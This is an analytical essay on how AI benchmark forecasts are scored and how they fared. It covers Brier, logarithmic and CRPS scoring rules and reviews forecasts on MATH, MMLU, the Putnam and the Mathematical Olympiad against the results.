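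| | Stated probability | Brier, gold | Logarithmic, gold | Brier, no gold | Logarithmic, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.0074 | 0.09 |

The superforecasters' penalty is 14% higher than the experts' under the Brier score and 54% higher under the logarithmic score. The Brier score depends on the distance between the stated probability and 100%. Both groups were more than 90 percentage points away, so both got nearly the maximum penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the gap between two penalties is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the stated probabilities. The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability, so the gap is 1.32.

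The difference between the Brier and logarithmic penalties grows as the probability given to an event that happens approaches zero. If the superforecasters had said 0.1%, their Brier penalty would have risen by 0.04 and their logarithmic penalty by 3.14. A forecast of 0% would have made the logarithmic penalty infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule makes a wrong forecast of zero "an unforgivable sin". *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) discusses a solar-flare forecast from the Korean Space Weather Agency that received an infinite penalty. It came last under the logarithmic score, although it did slightly better than a forecast from Trinity College Dublin under the Brier score.

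Dimitriadis and colleagues also show how the choice of scoring rule relates to decisions. A university that will redesign its exams if the chance of some AI result is at least 5% would act on a forecast of 8.6% but not on one of 2.3%. A university that waits for a 50% chance would act on neither. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold between 0% and 100%, so the narrow range between 2.3% and 8.6%, where the two forecasts lead to different decisions, counts for little. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near the ends, about five times as much at 5% as at 50%. It is therefore the better choice for people who need to prepare for unlikely events, but it is too harsh for those who will act only when something is more likely than not.

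One medal result is not enough to show which group was better at forecasting under either rule. If there had been no gold medal, the superforecasters would have had the lower penalty. To make up for their loss on this question, they would need about 18 similar questions to end in "no" under the Brier score, or about 20 under the logarithmic score.

Over many questions, the average penalty depends on discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are more likely to happen. Suppose that 30% of the events in a series happen. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, but their forecasts don't distinguish between the events. Another forecaster says 10% for half the events and 50% for the rest, and the events in each half happen at those rates. This forecaster is equally well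 calibrated but gets a better score, 0.17, because of their discrimination.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Most forecasting questions about benchmarks ask for a score rather than a yes or no. For these, the logarithmic rule bases the penalty on the forecast's probability density at the actual score, which is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to that percentage point. This gives Anna a penalty of 3.8 and Ben a penalty of 18.9.

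The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also takes account of how far the forecast is from the result. Its formula is ∫(F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability that the result y will be x or less, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for the forecasts at every possible threshold x. The total is in the same units as the result. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so it can be used to fairly compare people who give distributions with people who give one figure.

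Anna's CRPS is 6.7 points and Ben's is 5.4, so this rule ranks Ben first, even though he had practically ruled out the result. Both rules are proper, but this guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

The CRPS favours results near the forecast's median, even if the forecaster gave them no probability. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, considers this a serious weakness. It can easily arise with AI benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 5% to 15% if nobody trains a model for the test and 45% to 55% if somebody does, considers the two cases equally likely, and rules out anything in between. A result of 10% gives a CRPS of 10.4 points, while a result of 30% gives 9.2, which is better because lower scores are better.

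Du recommends always reporting the logarithmic score. One advantage is that it ranks forecasts the same way whether they are in percentage points or logits. The CRPS may not, because the logit scale greatly magnifies an error of a few points near 95%. The CRPS is still useful when being close matters, such as for someone who only wants a rough idea of next year's score.

### Comparing forecasters with simple rules

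A penalty means little until we know how hard the question was. Forecasters therefore compare their penalties with those of baselines, which are simple rules anyone could apply. The "no change" rule predicts that the latest value will stay the same, and the "continue the trend" rule extrapolates the trend. Skill is 1 minus the forecaster's penalty divided by the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does as well as the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

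A forecast of no change from June 2022 would have put the MATH score at 50.3% in June 2023, which was 19.3 points too low. Steinhardt's error was 3.4 points, so his skill against that baseline is 0.82. A straight trend line was 13.4 points too high, and his skill against it is 0.75. He beat both baselines comfortably, but on only one question.

Many forecasters fail to beat two simple rules, which are to predict no change or to extend the past trend. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts did much better than a typical individual, and there is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it didn't beat the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or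 quantities that change slowly. AI scores changed quickly in those years, so the overall result is a poor guide to how well "no change" would predict them.

The choice of baseline also affects the score, so anyone who picks it after seeing the result can make the same forecast look excellent or mediocre. For SWE-bench Verified, the programming test in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 7.1 points too high. Its skill is 0.73 against a baseline of "no change" from 55%, the starting score that some respondents used, but only 0.23 against "no change" from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. The "continue the trend" rule leaves even more choice, since FrontierMath extrapolations for the end of 2026 range from 57% to 96%.

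### One breakthrough, several questions

The results that settled both of Steinhardt's questions for June 2023 came from slightly different versions of GPT-4. If OpenAI had delayed the model's release until July, both results would probably have been lower, so the two questions were not independent tests of a forecaster.

Frongillo and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which questions that always have the same answer count as only one. When the connection is looser, a formula from *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), which concerns professional video-game contests, gives a rough idea of the loss. If N results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent results. At an illustrative correlation of 0.5, five questions count as about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand count as less than two.

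Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are probably not independent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with scores on the other three, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast, treats its questions as independent. Its developers accept that this could make the differences between systems look too certain, but expect the variety of topics to limit the problem. A survey made up of AI benchmarks has much less variety.

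Dependence between questions can even make the best forecaster lose. Frongillo and colleagues give an example that fits AI well if the shared cause is the pace of progress. Suppose every question has a 75% chance of "yes" if progress is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow, and nobody can tell which it will be. The right forecast for each question is 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. But an optimist who always says 75% can expect a better score of about 0.19 if progress is fast, and a pessimist who always says 25% can expect the same if it is slow. One of them will therefore look better than the forecaster who correctly said 50%, and adding more questions from the same year won't correct this.

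### How the resolution rule can decide the verdict

The dispute over calculators on MATH shows how much a result can depend on the rules. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 42.2% of the problems without code, 69.7% when it could write and run programs, and 84.3% when it was also prompted to check its answers with code.

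This last result came out in August 2023, too late for the June deadline, but it would have mattered for questions with later deadlines. It didn't count because calculators were not allowed, a rule specified in an early 2022 comment under Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Some forecasters hadn't seen the comment, and one complained that nothing in the text of a similar question ruled the result out.

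Supporters of the ban argued that many contest problems become far easier when a program can try a thousand possibilities, so a score with code no longer measures problem-solving. They added that the students who provided the human baseline had no calculators. Opponents replied that the model and the calculator run on the same hardware, and that a model could contain a calculator. But exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic, so it is workable to distinguish a model's own arithmetic from its use of a separate tool. Both kinds of score are useful, but the choice between them should not have been left to a comment.

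Counting a different result could have reversed the assessment of the crowd's forecast. For June 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The official result of 69.6% fell just below that range, so the crowd looks slightly too optimistic. If the 84.3% result had arrived two months earlier and had counted, the same forecast would have looked too pessimistic.

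Deadlines can matter just as much. Google published Minerva's 50.3% on the day the June 2022 question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the Hypermind forecast of 12.7%, now an example of badly underestimating AI, would have been too high. Some questions never get an answer. One question in the AI Digest survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025.

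### Costa's audit of the public record

All these methods assume that the results form a consistent record. Fabricio Costa tried to build a dated forecast of AI progress from public records, and concluded in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (August 2026) that the records didn't allow it without strong extra assumptions. The audit is a single-author preprint and covers 62 systems that Costa selected, not every system released.

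Costa wanted to relate the computing power used to train each system to its time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. Computing power was missing for 19 of the 27 systems with private weights, including all those from 2026. All 35 systems with public weights had a figure for computing power, but none had one for time horizon. The gaps therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose, and a forecaster can't treat them as random.

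Tests also changed between versions. METR measured seven of the systems with both the old and the new version of its test. Costa's fitted line implies that when the time horizon doubles on the old version, it is multiplied by about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that spans both versions would therefore show faster progress partly because of the new test. The estimate is rough because it uses so few systems. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in slope between two versions would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both.

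The record also relies heavily on METR's programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Any flaw in the programme's tasks or methods could affect all 52. By a standard measure, the record is as concentrated as one drawn from about 1.85 equally large sources. This figure partly reflects Costa's decision to build the sample around the data needed for the planned analysis.

The missing computing figures matter less for university-level mathematics and science than for Costa's project, because someone who extrapolates from earlier MATH scores doesn't need to know how much computing power went into each model. Changes between versions of a benchmark matter more. For example, a forecaster can join FrontierMath scores from before and after Epoch AI's correction into one trend only if enough systems have been tested on both versions.

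Costa asks forecasters to state the exact test version, the tools and computing budget allowed, and how they will score the forecast if the test changes.

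## Forecasts and results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

Few forecasting exercises meet Costa's conditions, but the contest that Steinhardt's research group commissioned in August 2021 comes fairly close. It used fixed benchmarks and dates, and required participants to give full probability distributions. Several other groups later forecast MATH and MMLU scores too, so forecasts on these two benchmarks are the best documented test so far of how well people predict AI scores.

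### The Hypermind contest

The group ran its contest on Hypermind, with four questions about benchmarks. Besides MATH and MMLU, these included Something Something v2 (which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video) and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system. Participants forecast the best score on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two further questions were about the computing power that countries and organisations would use.

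Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, and the total prize money rose with the deadline, from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. The blog Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, but Lifland, who took part, understood that anyone could enter. The results are therefore better evidence about how an interested, lightly paid crowd forecasts than about how elite forecasters do.

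| Benchmark | Crowd's median for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Systems got better at resisting altered images more slowly than the forecasters expected, which worried Steinhardt because this robustness matters for safety. But the forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. According to Planned Obsolescence, they had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

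Measured in logits, the crowd expected the MATH score to rise by 0.67 from 6.9%, but it rose by 2.61. The crowd expected the MMLU score to rise by 0.29 from 49.8%, but it rose by 0.74. The actual rise was almost four times the forecast on MATH and about two and a half times the forecast on MMLU.

The crowd's medians for MATH in the following years were 21%, 31% and 52%. Steinhardt found these figures wildly optimistic at the time, partly because they implied that progress would speed up. The forecast yearly gains do grow in percentage points, from about 6 to 21, but in logits they are 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88, which is close to a steady pace. The forecasts implied a total rise of 2.68 logits over four years, and actual performance rose by nearly that much in the first ten months.

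### Minerva

Google announced the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explain in *Minerva* that the company built the model by further training PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Standard cleaning of training text often removes the symbols and layout that give a formula its meaning, so the researchers kept them in the training data. They also showed the model several worked solutions before each new problem.

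Minerva's methods were fairly conventional. It used PaLM's design and had no calculator, although Dyer and Gur-Ari mention a common belief that solving such problems would require major changes to model design, outside tools such as a program for running code, or a deeper change of approach. Minerva also did not get its score mainly by reaching right answers through bad reasoning, which the researchers estimated happened on less than 8% of MATH problems for the medium-sized version.

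Minerva did worse on problems from real university courses. The researchers collected over two hundred from courses that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publishes online, in subjects such as differential equations, solid-state chemistry and special relativity, and Minerva solved 30.8% of them. The contest had no question about this test, although it is closer to what people mean by university-level competence than either MATH or MMLU. In 2022, the MATH score would have been a much too optimistic measure of how Minerva would do in a physics degree.

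Steinhardt heard that the timing of the announcement was a coincidence. If the announcement had come later, the crowd would have been wrong about the next year instead, because its 2021 median forecast for June 2023 was 21%, less than half of Minerva's score.

### Were the forecasters careless?

The forecasters had little financial reason to work hard. An average participant could expect about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast. The June 2022 forecasts paid even less, because most of the money was for later years. If the organisers split the first year's $3,000 equally among the six questions, the average payout for the MATH forecast was about $8.

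Hypermind's limit on the width of distributions may have mattered for MMLU, but it is a weak explanation for the error on MATH, where Lifland hadn't used all the available width. He would have given high scores more weight if the site had let him combine several distributions, but he doubted that this would have been enough.

Lifland published his forecasts and reasoning while the contest was open, linking to the reasoning in a comment on each question. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on every benchmark, and he particularly doubted the crowd's MATH forecast for 2025 because the problems looked extremely hard. He later called his own MATH forecast quite poor.

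Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. That was around thirty times what an average Hypermind participant could expect for a benchmark. Samotsvety forecast the 2026 MATH score using Elicit, a tool that allowed distributions of any shape. Its forecast put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile, which meant about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better than that by 2026. Minerva reached 50.3% four years early, in 2022. Samotsvety gave no forecast for 2022, but it would presumably have put 50.3% at a much higher percentile for that year.

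So low pay and an awkward website can't explain most of the error on MATH. Lack of technical knowledge isn't an obvious explanation either, because Steinhardt, whose group had created the benchmark, expected less progress than the crowd did. He wasn't sure that even the top of his range for 2025 would have included 50%. He suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, and recalls that at least one person called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The claim that experts would have done worse than the crowd in 2021 rests on his impression of his colleagues, since he had no forecasts from other researchers to check it against and Planned Obsolescence found none either.

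A very careful forecaster might still have assigned a higher probability to a large improvement. One reader of the results pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of what the best methods could achieve. This reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this judgment was made in hindsight.

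An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred, according to a comment under *Personal forecasting retrospective*. The commenter considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than an average question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding. In 2022 it was reasonable to see the Minerva result as a large forecasting error on one kind of test, but not yet as proof that forecasters were generally too cautious about AI.

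### The second round

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva, and encouraged other researchers to do the same. The table compares his median forecasts for June 2023 with the two crowds' medians at the time, as given in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

| Forecast made in July 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
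| Metaculus crowd | 74% | About 82% |
| Result on 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results fell well within Steinhardt's distributions. The Metaculus crowd gave very similar distributions but expected a little more progress, so its forecast was slightly worse on MATH and slightly better on MMLU. Steinhardt judged the crowd the better forecaster by a small margin. He had moved his MATH median towards the crowd's, so the two forecasts were not fully independent.

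Hypermind's forecast for MATH was respectable. It was 5.5 points too low, but the result fell inside its fairly narrow forecast distribution. On MMLU, the result was far outside the distribution for the second year running. The crowd expected the record to rise by 0.24 logits, and it rose by 1.12.

That error is hard to excuse, because Steinhardt had already published an estimate of 74.2%, above the crowd's median, for a model combining Minerva and Chinchilla. Hypermind accepted forecasts until the middle of August, so participants had about a month to read this and respond. One participant suspected that the site's traders knew less about AI than people elsewhere, and that the current scores shown on the page led uninformed forecasters to guess lower. The same participant asked whether some of the forecasts were left over from 2021. That would make the error more excusable, but the published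 discussion doesn't settle it.

A forecast can also look better than it was because people made it late. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a final median of 86.6%, with half the probability between 85.6% and 87.9%, for a question that resolved at 86.4%. By then GPT-4's score had been public since March 2023, so the forecasters were mostly predicting that nobody would beat it in the time left, which was much easier than predicting the result a year earlier.

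Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd roughly tied for first, followed by the AI experts from another tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts along with the others, and the resolution rule for MATH let him decide unclear cases. But he had published his forecasts and reasoning a year in advance, so readers could check his conclusions.

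The middle of the ranking was provisional because the other tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt therefore compared that tournament's 2024 forecasts with the Metaculus forecast from August 2023, which had the advantage of an extra year of results. The Metaculus forecast gave about a 25% chance on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, rather than the intended 5%. The chances of a score above the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%.

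Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%. But his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a score above 97.5%. Near the top of a benchmark, a 2.5-point difference can separate a reasonable upper limit from an overconfident one. Steinhardt thinks he did better because he had practised calibration, and most beginners make their intervals too narrow.

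The second round complicates a common summary of Steinhardt's experiment. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the experiment found that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. That is true of the Hypermind forecasts for June 2022, but experts made only informal remarks in that round. A year later, Steinhardt's and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts for MATH were both too high, and neither benchmark result was in the far tail of Steinhardt's distributions. Steinhardt became more optimistic about experts, provided they make formal numerical forecasts and have some reason to be accurate.

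### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that supplied the other two groups was much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022 to study threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts in these subjects. They went through four stages of discussion, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

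The first forecasts for MATH depended heavily on whether forecasters had heard about Google's Minerva model, which appeared around the time the forecasts were due. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was only 55%, less than five points above the score Google had just published for Minerva. Some superforecasters may have run out of time to take it into account. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because more of them had heard about Minerva. By the later stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal, and at least one participant had cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

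Discussion didn't always raise forecasts, though. The experts' forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030 started well above the superforecasters' and then fell. The two groups ended up between about $100 million and $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

In 2025 the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results on three AI benchmarks. The third, QuALITY, tests whether a system understands long passages of text.

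| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups had expected less progress, but the experts were closer. They gave the MATH result a probability of 21% and the MMLU result 25%, while the superforecasters gave 9.3% and 7.2%. Events with a probability of 21% or 25% happen fairly often, so the experts' forecasts were not unreasonable, especially since one strong model can raise both scores at once. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to defend. When the institute added the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the average probability for the four results was 24.6% among experts and 9.7% among superforecasters.

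This advantage disappeared over the full set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the questions were not about AI benchmarks, and the experts did worse on some of these. The superforecasters had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

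In all these cases the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This weakens the argument that the AI experts forecast AI more accurately because they understood it better. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI those expectations happened to be closer to the truth. The hydrogen and AI experts were not necessarily the same people, so this isn't evidence that one group was optimistic about everything.

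Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gain from choosing the best group over the worst. Individual participants failed to beat the simple rules, but they did beat a sample of educated members of the public. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

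The institute also hoped to learn whose long-term warnings deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and participants' estimates of long-term risk. A good record on MATH is therefore little reason to prefer someone's view of what AI will do by 2100, though it is a reason to listen to their forecasts for the next benchmark.

### The forecasts for 2025

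Both benchmarks were saturated by the end of 2024. In December 2023, Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the estimated level of human experts. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%, the best MATH score by 1 January 2025. The final crowd forecast of 95% was almost exactly right, but the 76 forecasters could revise their answers until the deadline.

The forecasts from 2021 were much harder to make, and they look very poor now. Hypermind's median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, which was at least 42 points too low. AI had passed that score by June 2023, two years early. When Steinhardt first saw the crowd's forecasts, he noted that their trend would reach 80% by about 2028, which he found hard to believe. AI reached 80% at least three years sooner. Samotsvety had thought it unlikely that the record would pass 50.3% even by 2026.

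The Metaculus crowd did far better in July 2022, less than a year after Hypermind's forecast. Its medians for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The MATH forecast was still at least 6.8 points too low, or 0.91 logits, which is a substantial error so close to 100%. But it was 36 points higher than Hypermind's forecast for the same date. The Metaculus forecasters had seen Minerva solve half the MATH problems, while the best score when Hypermind's crowd made its forecast was 6.9%. Minerva may not account for the whole gap, because the two crowds were different.

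## Forecasts and results on the Putnam, the Mathematical Olympiad and FrontierMath

In the main forecasts about the Putnam, people predicted the year by which AI would reach a certain standard, rather than its score in a certain year, as they did for MATH and MMLU. How the standard is described therefore matters more, because people can agree on what a system did and still disagree about whether it met the standard.

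### What AI researchers expected

The longest series of these forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them when AI will "perform as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam competition, and tells them that the problems have known solutions but are difficult for the best young mathematicians. The question's wording has hardly changed since the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

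According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Far fewer answered any one question about a task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each person in 2023 received only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people forecast each one.

The survey asks when a task will be feasible, defined as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent gives three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year is not quite the same as the median of the respondents' own dates, although people often describe it that way.

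The form of the question also affects the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the broader question of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first method gave 17 years and the second gave 34. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. Dates from these surveys are therefore rough, even if the respondents were well informed.

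In 2023, the experts expected AI to be able to do most of the 39 tasks within ten years, including the Putnam. The table compares their forecasts for three mathematical tasks with the results since then.

| Task in the 2023 survey | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam | 2033 at the latest | AI solved all 12 problems in December 2025, eight of them in exam time |
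| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Not clearly settled |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 | AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |

The Putnam forecast was too late but not unreasonable, since someone who gives a 50% chance by 2033 should also give a fair chance to 2025. The forecast for open problems was much worse. The respondents expected at least 17 years between the Putnam and the first solution of a famous open problem, but the actual gap was nine months. A gap of many years makes sense for people, since most students who do well in the Putnam never solve a famous problem, and those who do need years of further study. The respondents may have assumed that AI would develop in the same order and at a similar pace.

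Experts' forecasts for the Putnam did not change much after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Among people who answered in the first form, the dates forecast in 2023 were about three years earlier than those forecast in 2022. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about five years later to eleven years earlier, so there may have been no change.

Respondents to the next survey showed even less sign of learning about mathematics. Todd gives their forecast for solving an open problem as about 2054, four years later than the 2023 figure. They had meanwhile become more optimistic about AI in general, moving their date for machines that do every task better than people from 2047 to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It is odd to expect machines to beat people at everything twelve years before they solve one famous problem, though the two forecasts don't strictly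 contradict each other. A machine could be better than every mathematician and still be unable to solve a problem that none of them has solved. The two forecasts also came from partly different respondents.

These surveys probably missed many of the people who knew most. In 2023, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied. Portfolio notes that the organisers think the 2024 survey underrepresents the companies building the strongest systems, because these companies now publish less at such venues. The results are good evidence of what published academics believed, but weaker evidence of the views of the best-informed people.

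### AxiomProver and the 2025 Putnam

On 6 December 2025, an official proctor gave the young company Axiom Math each session's Putnam problems just after that session began. The company's system, AxiomProver, is a group of AI agents that work together to write proofs in Lean. It solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. Lean accepted all twelve proofs, and Axiom Math published them with a program that anyone can use to recheck them.

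Whether AxiomProver matched the best human entrants depends on whether its late solutions count. If each complete proof earns the full ten points, it had 80 points when the exam ended and 120 with the late solutions. The best student had 110, according to the MAA, but students don't get extra days. The survey question includes no time limit, so both readings are reasonable.

The figure of eight is a little generous as a comparison with human contestants, because Axiom Math counted every solution that arrived by 4 p.m. Pacific time, whereas students hand in their morning work before the afternoon session. The company also lists times of 185 minutes for A2, 270 for B1 and 354 for B5, although each session lasts 180 minutes. These times may be totals for several agents running in parallel. If they are not, some of the eight solutions would have come too late for a human contestant. However,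 using Lean puts the system at a disadvantage, since an incomplete formal proof proves nothing, while a student may earn a few points for a partial argument.

The time limit matters less under the survey's definition of "feasible", which was that a leading laboratory could reach the standard within a year if it tried. Axiom Math had worked on its system for only a few months when it came within three problems of the top student's score. A much larger company that had made the Putnam its main goal in early 2025 could very likely have matched that score. So the task may already have been feasible when AI Impacts ran its survey in December 2024, a year before anyone demonstrated it.

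AxiomProver surprised Axiom Math's staff by solving problems A3 and B1, which they had considered out of reach, according to the company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). B1 is about colouring the points of a plane, and the system had no special software for geometry. A3 is a game in which two players take turns changing the digits of a string and may never repeat a string. It belongs to combinatorics, which had been so hard for AI that many engineering teams had more or less given up on it. But the second player in A3 has a simple strategy that works whatever the first player does, so the proof doesn't need to follow every possible game.

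Nearly all the company's mathematicians failed to solve problem A6, which requires a proof about the exact power of 2 that divides certain differences in a rapidly growing sequence. One of the mathematicians recognised the relevant area of number theory and had the right idea, but couldn't finish the proof. AxiomProver proved it after the exam, with a clumsy calculation that no person would have written.

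On A4, people and the system took different approaches. The task is to find the smallest size of square matrix for which 2,025 matrices can be arranged in a ring so that each commutes with its two neighbours and with none of the others. Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. One mathematician found an arrangement with matrices of size 2,025 and suspected the answer grew with the length of the ring. Another suspected it was 3, but the two could find examples only for rings of up to ten matrices.

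AxiomProver made each matrix a projection onto its own direction in three-dimensional space. Two such projections commute only if their directions are perpendicular or lie along the same line. The problem then reduces to finding 2,025 different directions, each perpendicular only to its neighbours. This is possible, so size 3 is enough, and the mathematicians had already ruled out size 2. This neat idea shows that AxiomProver did more than search through cases faster than people can.

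AxiomProver had trouble with easy problems as well. In A5, the task is to find which patterns of rises and falls occur in the most orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. The staff and AxiomProver used the same natural argument, which a person can sketch in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean version took 2,054 lines and came after the exam.

Axiom Math's staff were about as well placed as anyone could be to forecast their system's performance. They had built it, knew its weaknesses and could read the problems, but they were still wrong about what it would do in the next few hours or days. An AI researcher in 2016, judging from the Putnam's general reputation, had a far harder task.

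### When the question asks for something else

In June 2026, six months after AxiomProver had solved all twelve Putnam problems, forecasters still expected a perfect Putnam score to be more than a year away. The median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will AI be capable of getting a perfect score* was 31 August 2027, based on 50 forecasters, with a range from June 2026 to December 2031.

The forecasters may still have been well informed. A perfect score normally means 120 points from human markers for work finished in six hours. AxiomProver needed extra days, and Lean, rather than a human marker, checked its proofs. A forecaster could accept that AI can solve every problem on a Putnam paper and still expect a long wait before it does so under full exam conditions.

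The Putnam is held each December, so if the question requires success on a new paper under exam conditions, AI can succeed only in that month. A median in August 2027 would then mean that the forecasters saw about an even chance of success on the December 2026 paper, the only one before the median date, not that they expected AI to become good enough in August 2027. The median may also be unreliable because there are few forecasters, and some may not have updated their answers since the AxiomProver result.

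The same thing happened with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its six problems demand long, inventive proofs but no university mathematics, so it is only a comparison for university-level competence. In 2024, AI systems failed to solve two problems, both in combinatorics. In July 2025 they reached gold level with one problem unsolved, again in combinatorics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given an AI gold medal a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%. The institute counted the 2025 result as that gold medal.

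A Metaculus question on when AI will win an Olympiad gold medal was still open in June 2026. The median forecast among its 300 forecasters was 17 October 2026, 15 months after AI systems achieved gold-level results. A related question, about an AI prize linked to the Olympiad, resolved "no" for 2025, and forecasters gave a 78% chance of "yes" for 2026.

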